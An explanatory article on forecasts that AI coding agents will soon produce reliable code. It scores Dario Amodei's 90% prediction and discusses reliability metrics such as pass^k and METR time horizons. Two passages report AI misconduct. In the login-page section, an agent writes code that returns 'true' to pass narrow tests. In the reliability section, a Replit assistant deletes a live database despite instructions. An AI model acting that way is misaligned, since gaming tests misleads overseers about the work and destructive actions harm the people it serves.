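# Predictions that AI coding systems would soon be reliable: their track record and how to score them

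## What people predict when they say AI code will soon be reliable

Software companies now have AI systems write much of their code, and the people who build and sell those systems have often predicted that the code will soon be good enough to use with little or no human checking. The designers of Fortran, one of the first programming languages, made similarly hopeful claims in 1954, and such predictions have become frequent since 2023. Some came true, some failed, and many are hard to judge because the speaker never said what would count as success. People act on these predictions, so a company can drop checks it still needs by believing one too early, or keep paying for work a machine could do by dismissing them all.

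### From a request to a merged change

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little human input. It is built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that can produce text, including code. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent works as a loop. The model issues an action, such as "run the tests". Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete.

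GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many software projects keep their code, describes how its agent, Copilot, usually works. A person writes up a task, such as a bug description, and assigns it to the agent. The agent starts a temporary computing environment, looks through the project's code and past discussions, changes some files and runs the tests. It also opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. When the work is done, the agent adds a description and tags the person for review. That person can send the change back with comments, which the agent treats as further instructions, or accept it and make it part of the shared code, which programmers call merging.

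Human checking can happen when someone words the task, reviews the pull request, or notices after release that something is broken. Predictions about reliable code are mostly about the review. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* requires approval before any merge from a human other than the developer who requested the change. Besides looking for mistakes, reviewers work out what the change is for, assess its risks, ask for clarification and weigh the test results before deciding whether the project can safely accept it (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*).

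In practice, review is often looser. In *We have a Slopware Factory*, a developer at the software company Sentry describes asking the in-house agent, over the office chat, to remove an abandoned experiment, without naming any files or giving any background. The agent searched old conversations, found the feature, deleted it and opened a pull request. The developer says he barely looked at the code before approving it, and he relied on the automated tests to catch anything he had missed. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of his time. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all, and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) call this pattern closed-loop AI review, but caution that a person may have looked at the same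 changes without leaving a trace in their data. Written policies, however, usually require human involvement. Another study that Rahman and colleagues cite found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and 74% of those policies required it.

Nine engineers on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork product merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026, or about 135 each, according to Brekelmans (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*. Nobody reads 135 changes closely in a working day, and the team does not claim to have done so. Automated checks and agent reviewers went over every change, while the engineers focused on the riskier ones and on cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. "Human review" can therefore already mean anything from line-by-line reading to cursory approval, so a prediction that it will end needs to specify which kind.

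AI coding tools have changed quickly. Spargo's *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft underestimated AI before changing its engineering strategy* recounts that the first version of Copilot, which GitHub released as a preview on 29 June 2021, suggested lines and whole functions in the editor for the programmer to accept or reject. Three years later most AI coding products still offered only completion and chat, according to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周* (2026), a Chinese write-up of a talk by Boris Cherny. Cherny joined the AI company Anthropic in 2024 and built Claude Code there, an agent that works directly on a user's files and runs commands. Anthropic released it to the public in May 2025. Constantin's *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (2026) reports that Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has since said the traditional code editor faded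 within six months of that release. By February 2026 between 22% and 29% of about 128,000 active GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents, in a count that Milanese and colleagues cite. By August 2026 Cherny was describing agents that ran for days or weeks, including one that spent 11 days rewriting a body of code in a different programming language after a single instruction. He was describing his own employer's product, and the length of a run doesn't show whether the result was correct.

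### Four different predictions

"AI will soon write reliable code" can mean at least four things:

- AI will write most of the code.
- AI will complete whole engineering tasks, from the request to the working result.
- AI's code will need no human review.
- Companies will no longer need software engineers.

Speakers slide from one to another, often within a paragraph, and headlines slide further. The four need different evidence.

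Predictions that AI will write most of the code are about who writes it, not how good it is. In the best-known one, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the same week that 20–30% was more likely. The share is hard to measure. In January 2026, Cherny put Anthropic's company-wide figure at "pretty much 100%", while a company spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Even an accurate figure would be little evidence of quality, because code that a person has to check and send back three times still counts as written by AI.

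Some people make the larger claim that AI will soon complete whole tasks. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that the year would bring an agent with roughly the abilities of a good mid-level engineer. A year later at Davos, Amodei said the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. Researchers often test this ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Some express the result as a time horizon, the length of task a system can manage. *We are all Product Engineers now* (Voss, 2026) argues that the cost of writing code has already collapsed, but that agents remain mediocre at much of what comes afterwards, including reviewing, testing, fixing bugs and running the software for real users. Voss expects agents to get better at this work soon.

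Justin McCarthy, a co-founder of the software company StrongDM, already runs a team under the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans", which he sets out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). In *What I believe about the future of software development* (Ball, 2026), the programmer and author Thorsten Ball expects everyone to stop reviewing code, because people will no longer be able to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time.

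A comparison with compilers shows how strong this claim is. A compiler translates what a programmer writes into instructions a computer can run, and hardly anyone reads its output. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) explains that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the original, and any failure to do so is a bug in the compiler. A coding agent starts from a request in English, which leaves most of the details open. There is no complete original to check the result against, so somebody has to judge whether the agent filled the gaps sensibly.

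The claim that engineers will not be needed is about jobs, and it could prove false even if all the others come true. Ball, who thinks review is finished, also thinks the craft of building software will matter more than ever, because somebody still has to know which problem to solve and when to ship. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects programmers to be busier as software gets cheaper and people want more of it, as reported in The Hans India's *Sam Altman*. By Spargo's account, Nadella first doubted that AI could write software, then wondered whether engineers would still be needed, and now thinks the profession will continue with different daily work.

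### A login page that works

AI can write all of the code without reducing the need for review. In an invented example, a small shop asks a coding agent to add a login page to its website. The agent writes all 200 lines, and its own tests confirm that the right password lets customers in and a wrong one produces an error message. But one line records every login attempt, including the password in plain text, in a log file meant to help trace faults. Anyone who can open the log, perhaps including an outside firm that stores it, can now read every customer's password.

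AI wrote 100% of the lines in this feature, and a manager watching a demonstration would say that the agent had finished the task. The shop still needs review because the leak doesn't show on the screen. To catch it, someone has to read the line that causes it or have thought beforehand to test what goes into the logs.

McCarthy's team met a cruder version of the problem. Its agent began writing code that just returned "true", which can pass a narrow test but is useless as software. The team responded by writing what it calls scenarios, rather than bringing back human reviewers. Scenarios describe what a user should be able to do and are often kept separate from the code. The team estimates what fraction of the agent's runs through them would satisfy a user. This is quite elaborate checking, though nobody reads the code. Scenarios like these would probably catch a login page that lets everybody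 in, but they would miss the password in the log file unless somebody had written a scenario about log files.

More AI-written code can make reviewing harder. If a hypothetical team's agents got 99 of every 100 changes right, the team would merge about one bad change every ten days at ten changes a day. At 1,211 changes a day, the Cowork team's count, it would merge about twelve bad changes daily without knowing in advance which ones they were. Rahman and colleagues see a general strain here, since agents make a change less work to produce without necessarily making it less work to review. The share of lines written by AI doesn't measure the agents' reliability, which is how often they do a stated kind of task correctly under a stated amount of human checking. A team needs to know that reliability before it gives up review.

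### Terms for keeping score

A forecast is a statement about the future that is definite enough to turn out wrong, such as "By the end of 2027 a large bank will process payments with code that no person has read." "AI will transform programming" hardly qualifies because it is so vague. A milestone is a defined capability or event whose arrival someone can date, such as the bank's use of unread code to process payments.

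Resolving a prediction means deciding whether it came true, under rules set in advance where possible. Without such rules, the answer may depend on who reported the prediction. For example, two articles word Boris Cherny's forecast about engineers' jobs in 2026 differently. Infobae's *El creador de Claude Code prevé que los empleos de ingeniero* (2026), which draws on a CNN interview, reports that he expects the jobs to start disappearing before the end of the year. iDNES.cz's *Muž, který naučil AI programovat. Boris Cherny z Anthropicu mění práci lidí*, which also draws on CNN, reports that he predicted in March that the profession would start to change markedly by then. According to Infobae, CNN found a few weeks before the deadline that the job still existed but involved different tasks. The prediction therefore seems to have come true as iDNES.cz worded it, but so far not as Infobae did.

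The base rate is the share of comparable past claims that came true by their deadline. If 20 people said a milestone was a year away and five were right, the base rate is 25%, which is a reasonable starting estimate for the twenty-first claim. It is difficult to decide which claims are comparable. Claims about AI's share of the code will have a different base rate from claims about ending review, and a combined rate would not be accurate for either group.

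Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. One miss at 70% therefore doesn't show poor calibration, though ten misses out of ten would. Nobody can check the calibration of a forecaster who only ever says "soon" or "very likely".

### Two readings of the record

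People who have followed these claims draw opposite lessons from them. Some conclude that the claims fail so regularly that a sensible listener can discount them. They point out that the speakers often have a product to sell, and that programmers are still checking code after the predicted date passes. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* took this view of the 90% claim, which its headline described as nowhere near reality.

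The other reading is that the claims are right in direction but months early, so discounting them is the larger mistake. The blogger John Gruber had put the same Amodei claim in his calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. When the day came, he wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei was not exactly right, but that AI might well be generating 90% or more of that day's new code. He added that much of it was software nobody would otherwise have written. He still expected people to write some code, or at least approve it line by line, for the next few years.

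The disagreement is about whether a milestone missed by its deadline will be reached within months, as it should be if the claims are merely early, or still be missing years later, as it should be if they are empty. The answer could differ among the four predictions, so a listener could be wrong to discount Amodei's claim about the share of code but right to discount Ball's about review.

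## Turning a public claim into a question with an answer

ITPro judged Dario Amodei's 90% claim after six months and found it nowhere near true. John Gruber judged it after a year and found it roughly right. They could both be correct, since AI's share of the code had another six months to rise. To say whether a claim came true, someone first has to turn it into a question with one answer. The steps are:

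1. Find the speaker's exact words and the date, and read the whole answer they came from.
2. Decide whose code the claim covers.
3. Decide what to count, such as lines of merged code.
4. Turn the deadline into a calendar date.
5. Decide how much commitment the hedges leave, as a probability if possible.
6. Name who will decide the outcome, and from what evidence.
7. Before looking at the outcome, write down a strict reading, the most demanding that the wording fairly allows, and a lenient one, the most generous.

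The last step stops people from choosing a reading to fit the result. Someone who already knows that a company reached 50% by one measure and 90% by another can easily come to believe that the speaker meant the convenient one. It is too late to take that precaution with an old and famous claim, so the best substitute is to work out the possible readings from the transcript alone and then give a verdict on each.

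### What Amodei said

On 10 March 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic what AI would do to jobs. Amodei predicted when AI would be writing 90% of the code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. The Council published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025).

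He then said the programmer would still have to specify what the software was for, settle the overall design, make it work with other people's code and use common sense to tell a secure design from an insecure one. He expected AI to take over these jobs eventually, but gave no date. Until then, people would still judge whether the code was any good.

Reports of his claim soon differed from what he said. Three days later Fore quoted the "may" accurately, but a photo caption on the same article said AI would be writing all code by that time next year. ITPro described the claim as AI writing 90% of the code that developers had previously been producing. That would mean AI replacing work people already did, but AI could also reach 90% by adding a lot of new code to what people still write.

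Amodei himself also misremembered the date of his prediction. In February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had made it "about eight or nine months ago", but it had been eleven. Dating the claim from that remark would put the six-month deadline in November or December 2025 instead of September.

### Whose code, and which code

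Going by the transcript, Amodei could mean everyone's code or only Anthropic's. "The code" and "a world" sound like everyone's, but he introduced the prediction with "what we are finding", which sounds more like news from inside Anthropic.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged the claim in October 2025 in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He read it as a prediction about Anthropic, which he called the charitable choice, and thought it would look substantially worse as one about all professional software engineering. A contributor to *Dario Amodei*, a forum thread on the claim, wasn't sure this reading was charitable, because AI might write a larger share of the code at companies doing routine, repetitive work than at a company building something new. Anthropic does, however, have extra reasons to use its own product.

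Amodei's later defence fits the wider reading better. In October 2025 he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. If he had meant only Anthropic, he would have had little reason to mention other companies or to limit the claim to those ones. The strict reading therefore covers the whole software industry, and the lenient one covers only Anthropic.

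The question also needs a unit. Amodei spoke of lines of code when he restated the claim to Patel, and most people count lines. Another contributor to the forum thread objected that anyone can write a short program that produces as many lines as they like, and judged the prediction "False in the relevant sense". The contributor thought it would be better to count code merged at big technology companies, and that AI was probably writing less than 90% of that code at the time.

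Greenblatt also chose to count only merged code of the kind that Anthropic's staff write or might have written. He excluded code that models generate during their own training, and probably one-off code that nobody merges. But he included code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it was the sort of thing people do.

Whether one-off scripts count can decide the answer. A one-off script is a short program that somebody runs once, perhaps to draw a chart. Suppose a company merges 100,000 lines of code in a month, and AI wrote 50,000 of them. In the same month, its AI agents write another 400,000 lines of one-off scripts. AI's share of the merged code is 50%, but its share of all the code is 450,000 lines out of 500,000, or 90%.

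Those numbers are invented, but they are close to Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic in October 2025. He put AI's share at about 50% of merged lines across the company, and probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included every script that was at all useful. He doubted that most listeners would think Amodei meant the broader count.

### The deadline and the word "may"

The deadline for the first half of Amodei's claim was 10 September 2025, six months after 10 March. Holding him to June would be harsh, because a prediction of "three to six months" fails only if it hasn't come true after six months. The deadline for the second half was 10 March 2026.

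Greenblatt converted Amodei's mild hedge, "I think", into a probability. If Amodei's best guess was the middle of his range, four and a half months, he gave the event a 50% chance of happening by then and perhaps 65% within six months. Greenblatt calculated from this that he had gained a little over one "bit" of credit for doubting the prediction, a unit explained under *Scoring a single claim*. The 65% is Greenblatt's inference, and Amodei might not accept it.

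The second half is harder to score because a statement that something may happen stays true whether it happens or not. If AI had been writing 60% of the world's code in March 2026, Amodei could fairly have replied that he had only raised a possibility. Reading "may" as "will", as in the photo caption, gives a prediction that can fail, but it changes what he claimed.

A scorer can leave such a sentence out of the tally, or give it a probability and say that the number is the scorer's own. A probability of 30%, for example, would mean the event probably won't happen, so its failure to happen would count very little against Amodei. He did give a confidence of 70% or 80% on the same evening, but that was for the claim that within two to four years AI systems would be able to do anything a person can do on a computer, so the number can't be applied to the claim about code.

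### What happened at Anthropic

When Amodei spoke, his company's model, Claude, was writing very little of Anthropic's merged code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the share at a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code. The prediction therefore required a huge change in half a year.

In September 2025, as the deadline arrived, Amodei said Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. This range doesn't settle whether his prediction came true, because 90% would fulfill the prediction but 70% would clearly fall short.

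At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in October, Amodei said that some people thought his prediction was wrong, but that within Anthropic it was "absolutely true". Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied "On many teams", though "not uniformly". That is a much smaller claim than 90% of all the code. If half of a company's code came from teams where AI wrote 90% and the other half from teams where it wrote 20%, AI would have written 55% of the company's code.

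The qualification wasn't widely repeated. The Daily Star's *AI writes 90% of company code at Anthropic, says CEO* (2025) reported that AI generated about 90% of the code used within the company. Greenblatt did not blame journalists for such reports. He thought Amodei should have clearly corrected the record, and he worried less about the over-optimistic prediction than about Amodei not admitting it was wrong.

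Greenblatt's figure of about 50% rests on public statements and private conversations, some with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it. He had also predicted that Amodei would be wrong, which gave him a small stake in the answer. But he was specific about what he was counting. He believed that a minority of teams had reached 90%, and that the company as a whole would get there 9 to 15 months after the original statement, between December 2025 and June 2026.

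By January 2026 Boris Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while its spokesperson said 70% to 90%. Nolan also reports that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. Claude Code is Cherny's product, and he had not edited a line by hand for over two months, shipping 27 pull requests one day and 22 the next. He may have been generalising from the part of the company where AI's share was highest.

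Greenblatt had asked Anthropic to publish a number in a more formal document and explain how it was measured. *When AI builds itself* came close to doing this, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026. A footnote explains that the company's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their public estimates of 90% or more. This supports Greenblatt's guess about where the two sets of numbers came from.

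According to the same footnote, the 80% figure is conservative. Anthropic's method of attributing lines to Claude misses some of the lines it wrote, and the remaining lines include code that other software generated, not people. Suppose that out of every 100 lines, Claude wrote 82, other software generated 9 and people typed 9. Claude's share of all the lines would be 82%, but its share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be about 90%.

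The company may have crossed 90% by the spring of 2026 on one fair way of counting, but on the plainest count, the figure of "more than 80%" doesn't establish that it did. By then fourteen months had passed and Greenblatt's range had only one month left, so even the sceptic's estimate may have been a little early.

### What happened elsewhere

Nobody has counted all the world's code, so testing the wider reading depends on scattered figures, mostly from executives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 25% in October 2024 and "well over 30%" in April 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Says AI Is Doing Over 30% of Tasks*. Google later reported 50% and then 75%, both below 90%.

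Satya Nadella's estimate for Microsoft, also from April 2025, lost its qualifications when it was reported. ITPro quotes him as saying that "maybe 20%, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repositories and some of its projects was "probably all written by software", which could include tools other than AI models. ITPro's own summary said he had confirmed a figure of around 30% for AI.

Some numbers that people quote alongside these measure other things. Benioff's "up to 50%", in *Fortune* (2025), was a share of all work in areas such as engineering and customer support. Cloudsmith's 42%, which ITPro cites, was the share of developers who had AI-filled codebases. *Fortune* describes such announcements as a way for chief executives to show off that reliably attracts investors' attention, so an executive with a choice of counts has a reason to pick the highest.

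Researchers who examined the code itself provide a better check. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* which estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US contributors submitted to GitHub. The percentages were lower in other countries. The study covers one language on one site, but it doesn't rely on a company's account of its own success.

The Information's *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* asked Claude about the prediction, and Claude graded it F. Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of production code. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, though the estimate is in line with the other evidence. The column also shows why calendar dates are useful. It appeared in the week of the 2 September 2025 Google antitrust ruling and said that more than six months had passed, but the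 deadline was still several days away. With the share so far below 90%, those days could not have changed the result.

### What the share leaves out

Even with a perfect count of lines, we would know little about how much faster people were working. A commenter on the forum copy of *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* pointed out that the total amount of code isn't fixed. When a tool makes a certain kind of code easier to produce, people produce more of it. A team that used to write 1,000 lines a week by hand might still do so while an agent adds 9,000 lines of automated tests. AI would then be writing 90% of the team's code without having replaced any of its old work. The tests may well be useful, but the percentage doesn't show how useful.

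Another commenter said that Claude wrote more than 90% of their lines of code, but mostly as a kind of automated keyboard under close supervision. Perhaps 10% of the time, it did something interesting on its own that reached production without heavy rewriting.

Estimates of the productivity gain vary. Amodei said at Dreamforce that teams were roughly ten times as productive, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Greenblatt guessed in the same month that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI were writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

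Anthropic's later data suggest further progress, but they also show how loosely lines of code and output are connected. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the true gain. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thought the real figure was somewhat lower.

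The share is an even weaker measure of reliability, since it includes code that engineers had to send back. In late 2025, many of Anthropic's staff believed that Claude's code was still worse than human code, even though Claude was already writing around half of the code the company merged by Greenblatt's estimate, or more by Amodei's.

### Amodei's side

Amodei has reason to say that people have repeatedly misunderstood him. He told Patel that they thought he was predicting companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He did not predict that in March 2025, when he described the work that programmers would still do and expected their productivity to rise as long as some of that work remained. At Dreamforce he said that if Claude writes 90% of the code, a company usually needs as many engineers as before, and perhaps more.

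He also agrees that the share of lines is "a very weak criterion". In his account it is the first point on a spectrum. AI writing all the lines comes next, followed by AI doing 90% and then 100% of the tasks that engineers do today, including testing and setting up the machines their software runs on. A 90% fall in the demand for engineers is further along still. (His January 2026 claim about software engineering from start to finish belongs to the later part of this spectrum.)

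Amodei was right about the direction of the change, and right that it would be fast. The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code went from low single digits to more than 80% in about fifteen months. Arvind Krishna of IBM, who answered Amodei's 90% with 20–30%, was much further from the eventual figure at Anthropic. Anyone who had dismissed Amodei's claim entirely would have been badly unprepared for 2026.

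His defence of the deadline is weaker. He told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", but by that standard it had already come true when he made it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that AI had written 95% or more of the code at roughly a quarter of the start-ups in its winter 2025 group, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Those start-ups were in the programme at about the time of Amodei's talk.

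### The verdicts

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code across the software industry by 10 September 2025 (strict) | False by a wide margin. The available figures run from about 20% to 40%. |
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's merged code by the same date | False. The share was about half in October 2025, on Greenblatt's estimate, and over 80% in May 2026. |
| AI writes 90% of all useful code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts, by the same date (lenient) | Possibly true. Nobody has published a count. |
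| AI writes essentially all code by 10 March 2026, with "may" left in | Not a prediction that could fail. |
| The same, with "may" changed to "will" | False for the industry, and probably false for Anthropic's merged code. |

The second row is the best basis for a single verdict. It uses a generous reading of whose code Amodei meant, and it counts what people usually mean by the code an engineer writes. On that reading, his prediction missed its deadline by at least several months.

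### A template

The same fields will do for most claims about AI and code:

- **Words and date:** the exact quotation, with the sentences around it.
- **Whose code:** one company, a named list of companies, or the industry.
- **What counts:** the unit, and whether scripts, tests and automatically generated code are in or out.
- **Deadline:** a calendar date.
- **Probability:** the speaker's own, or the scorer's estimate, labelled as such.
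- **Evidence:** who decides and from what source, and what happens if that source publishes nothing.
- **Strict and lenient readings:** one sentence each, with the date of writing.

In January 2026, Cherny thought that "most of the industry" would see figures similar to Anthropic's "in the coming months", with some companies taking longer. This claim could be turned into a strict question or a lenient one. The strict question might be whether AI will write at least 95% of merged code at more than half of all software companies by 31 July 2026. The lenient question might be whether at least six of ten large software companies, named in advance, will report a figure of 70% or more by 31 January 2027, using whatever count they choose. The 70% is the bottom of the range that Anthropic's spokesperson gave in January 2026. If fewer than six of the ten publish a figure, the lenient question stays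 unresolved. Google's 75% would count as one of the six.

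## Choosing a standard of reliability

Counting merged lines would settle Cherny's forecast about the rest of the industry. A forecast that AI's code will be reliable also needs a standard for how often the code has to be right, and a way to check whether it is. An agent that gets nine tasks in ten right could be very useful to a team that reviews every change before merging it, but dangerous to a team that reviews none.

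### Passing once and passing every time

The easiest standard to apply is passing the tests once. The agent tries each task in a benchmark, automated tests check the result, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it passes. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark of real problems reported on GitHub, allows one attempt per problem, so it can't show how much results would vary between attempts, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out. A single pass also doesn't rule out faults that the tests don't check for, such as the login page's password leak.

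A harder standard requires success on every one of several attempts at the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, measures this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight is 0.9 to the power 8, or 43%.

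If an agent solves 90% of tasks on average and every task is equally hard for it, its pass^8, the chance that it solves a task on all eight attempts, is 43%. That is the lowest pass^8 a 90% average allows. If the agent instead always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other ten, its pass^8 is 90%, because repeating a task never changes the result. Real agents fall between these extremes. On τ-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on one attempt and 25% on all eight. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 2%.

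*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports a larger test, with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, succeeded on 58% of single attempts and had an estimated 47% chance of succeeding on all 20. Four models beat it on single attempts, but only one, Claude Opus 5, beat it on all 20. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but had only an 18% chance of solving a task every time. (The all-20 figures are slightly generous. For the older GPT-5.2 the estimate is 12%, though it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks, or 9%, on every attempt.)

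Which of Kimi-K3's numbers matters depends on whether a team has a separate way to identify a good result. With excellent tests, the team can run an agent 20 times and keep an attempt that passes, but without them it can't tell which attempt to keep.

Teams mostly give an agent different tasks rather than repeating the same one. If it gets 90% of randomly chosen tasks right, it has a 43% chance of getting eight of them all right, even if it always fails on the same kinds of task. In that case, though, a team can learn which kinds those are and assign them to people.

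### Beyond the tests

Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, can reject code that passes its tests if it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project's design. Their decisions are therefore a better standard than tests alone, and *How dependable AI-written code was at each date* gives the acceptance rates. But acceptance also depends on the maintainer. The Sentry developer approved a deletion he had barely looked at, and a maintainer may turn down good code for a feature nobody wants.

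Defects found after release are closer to what users care about, since they include mistakes that both tests and reviewers missed. But counting them takes time, and the count includes only the faults somebody notices. The shop's password leak would not be counted until someone opened the log. A program with few users will also look more reliable than a heavily used one with the same faults.

The most demanding standard is the compiler standard. Code meets it when people can safely use the code without reading it, as they do with a compiler's output, because they would find too few problems to justify the time. A team can stop reading code before the code meets this standard. McCarthy's team already forbids human review, which shows that the team trusts its other checks, but doesn't show how often those checks let a bad change through.

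At the Cowork team's rate of 1,211 changes a day, about 99.997% would have to be right to limit bad ones to one a month. The failure rate a team can tolerate also depends on the harm a bad change could do. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026).

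### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four parts:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or a data format changes.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its good answers from its bad ones.
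- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

Each task was run five times. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and four out of five give only 0.36. Five failures also give 1, so a high score is useful only if accuracy is also high.

Across 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The models' confidence came to match their success rates more closely, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

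The two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA, don't test coding. GAIA has general assistant tasks such as finding information online. The researchers also used only one software set-up for each benchmark. Their results are a reason to doubt that reliability automatically keeps pace with accuracy, but they don't show how reliable coding agents are.

A standard of reliability should measure more than accuracy, because two agents that are both 90% accurate can need very different amounts of checking. If one flags most of its failures as doubtful, people can limit their checking to the work it flags, but they have to check everything from an agent that is equally confident about all its work. Accuracy is enough only at 100%, since an agent that is always right is also consistent.

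*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to the list, for systems that act on the outside world. This matters a lot for code, because a team can often undo a bad change to a web page in minutes but may be unable to restore lost data. Rabanser and colleagues mention that an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

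### The time horizon

A success rate means little without information about how hard the tasks were. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The AI itself usually takes much less time than the person would.

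METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and research. In January 2026, METR expanded it to 228, and the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR determines each task's length by timing people who complete it or, if no such timing is available, by having a researcher estimate it. A model usually attempts each task about eight times, and a scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

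METR then fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by the statistician Alexander Barry, gives the formula, which is equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length, a scale on which each doubling takes up the same space. The curve starts near 100% for very short tasks, passes through 50% at h and flattens out towards zero for very long ones. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

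The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes and the 99% horizon is about 36 seconds. So a 50% horizon of an hour doesn't mean that a company can hand over all its one-hour tasks.

### What higher reliability costs

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simpler way to convert a time horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by how long the work takes a human. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task, it has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

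The chance of completing a task of length t is therefore (1/2)^(t/h). Setting this equal to a success rate q and solving for t gives:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

At 80% the horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and at 99% it is 0.0145 of it, or about one sixty-ninth. Suppose a model completes one-hour tasks half the time. To complete them 99% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of 69 hours, which takes 6.1 doublings. (*Forecasting from the next claim* turns doublings into dates.)

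Ord's assumption of a constant chance of failure worked fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. It fits Claude Opus 4.5, a later Anthropic model, poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's results on the original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The assumption would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The actual ratio is 0.09, so going from 50% to 80% reliability takes 3.4 doublings of the horizon instead of the predicted 1.6.

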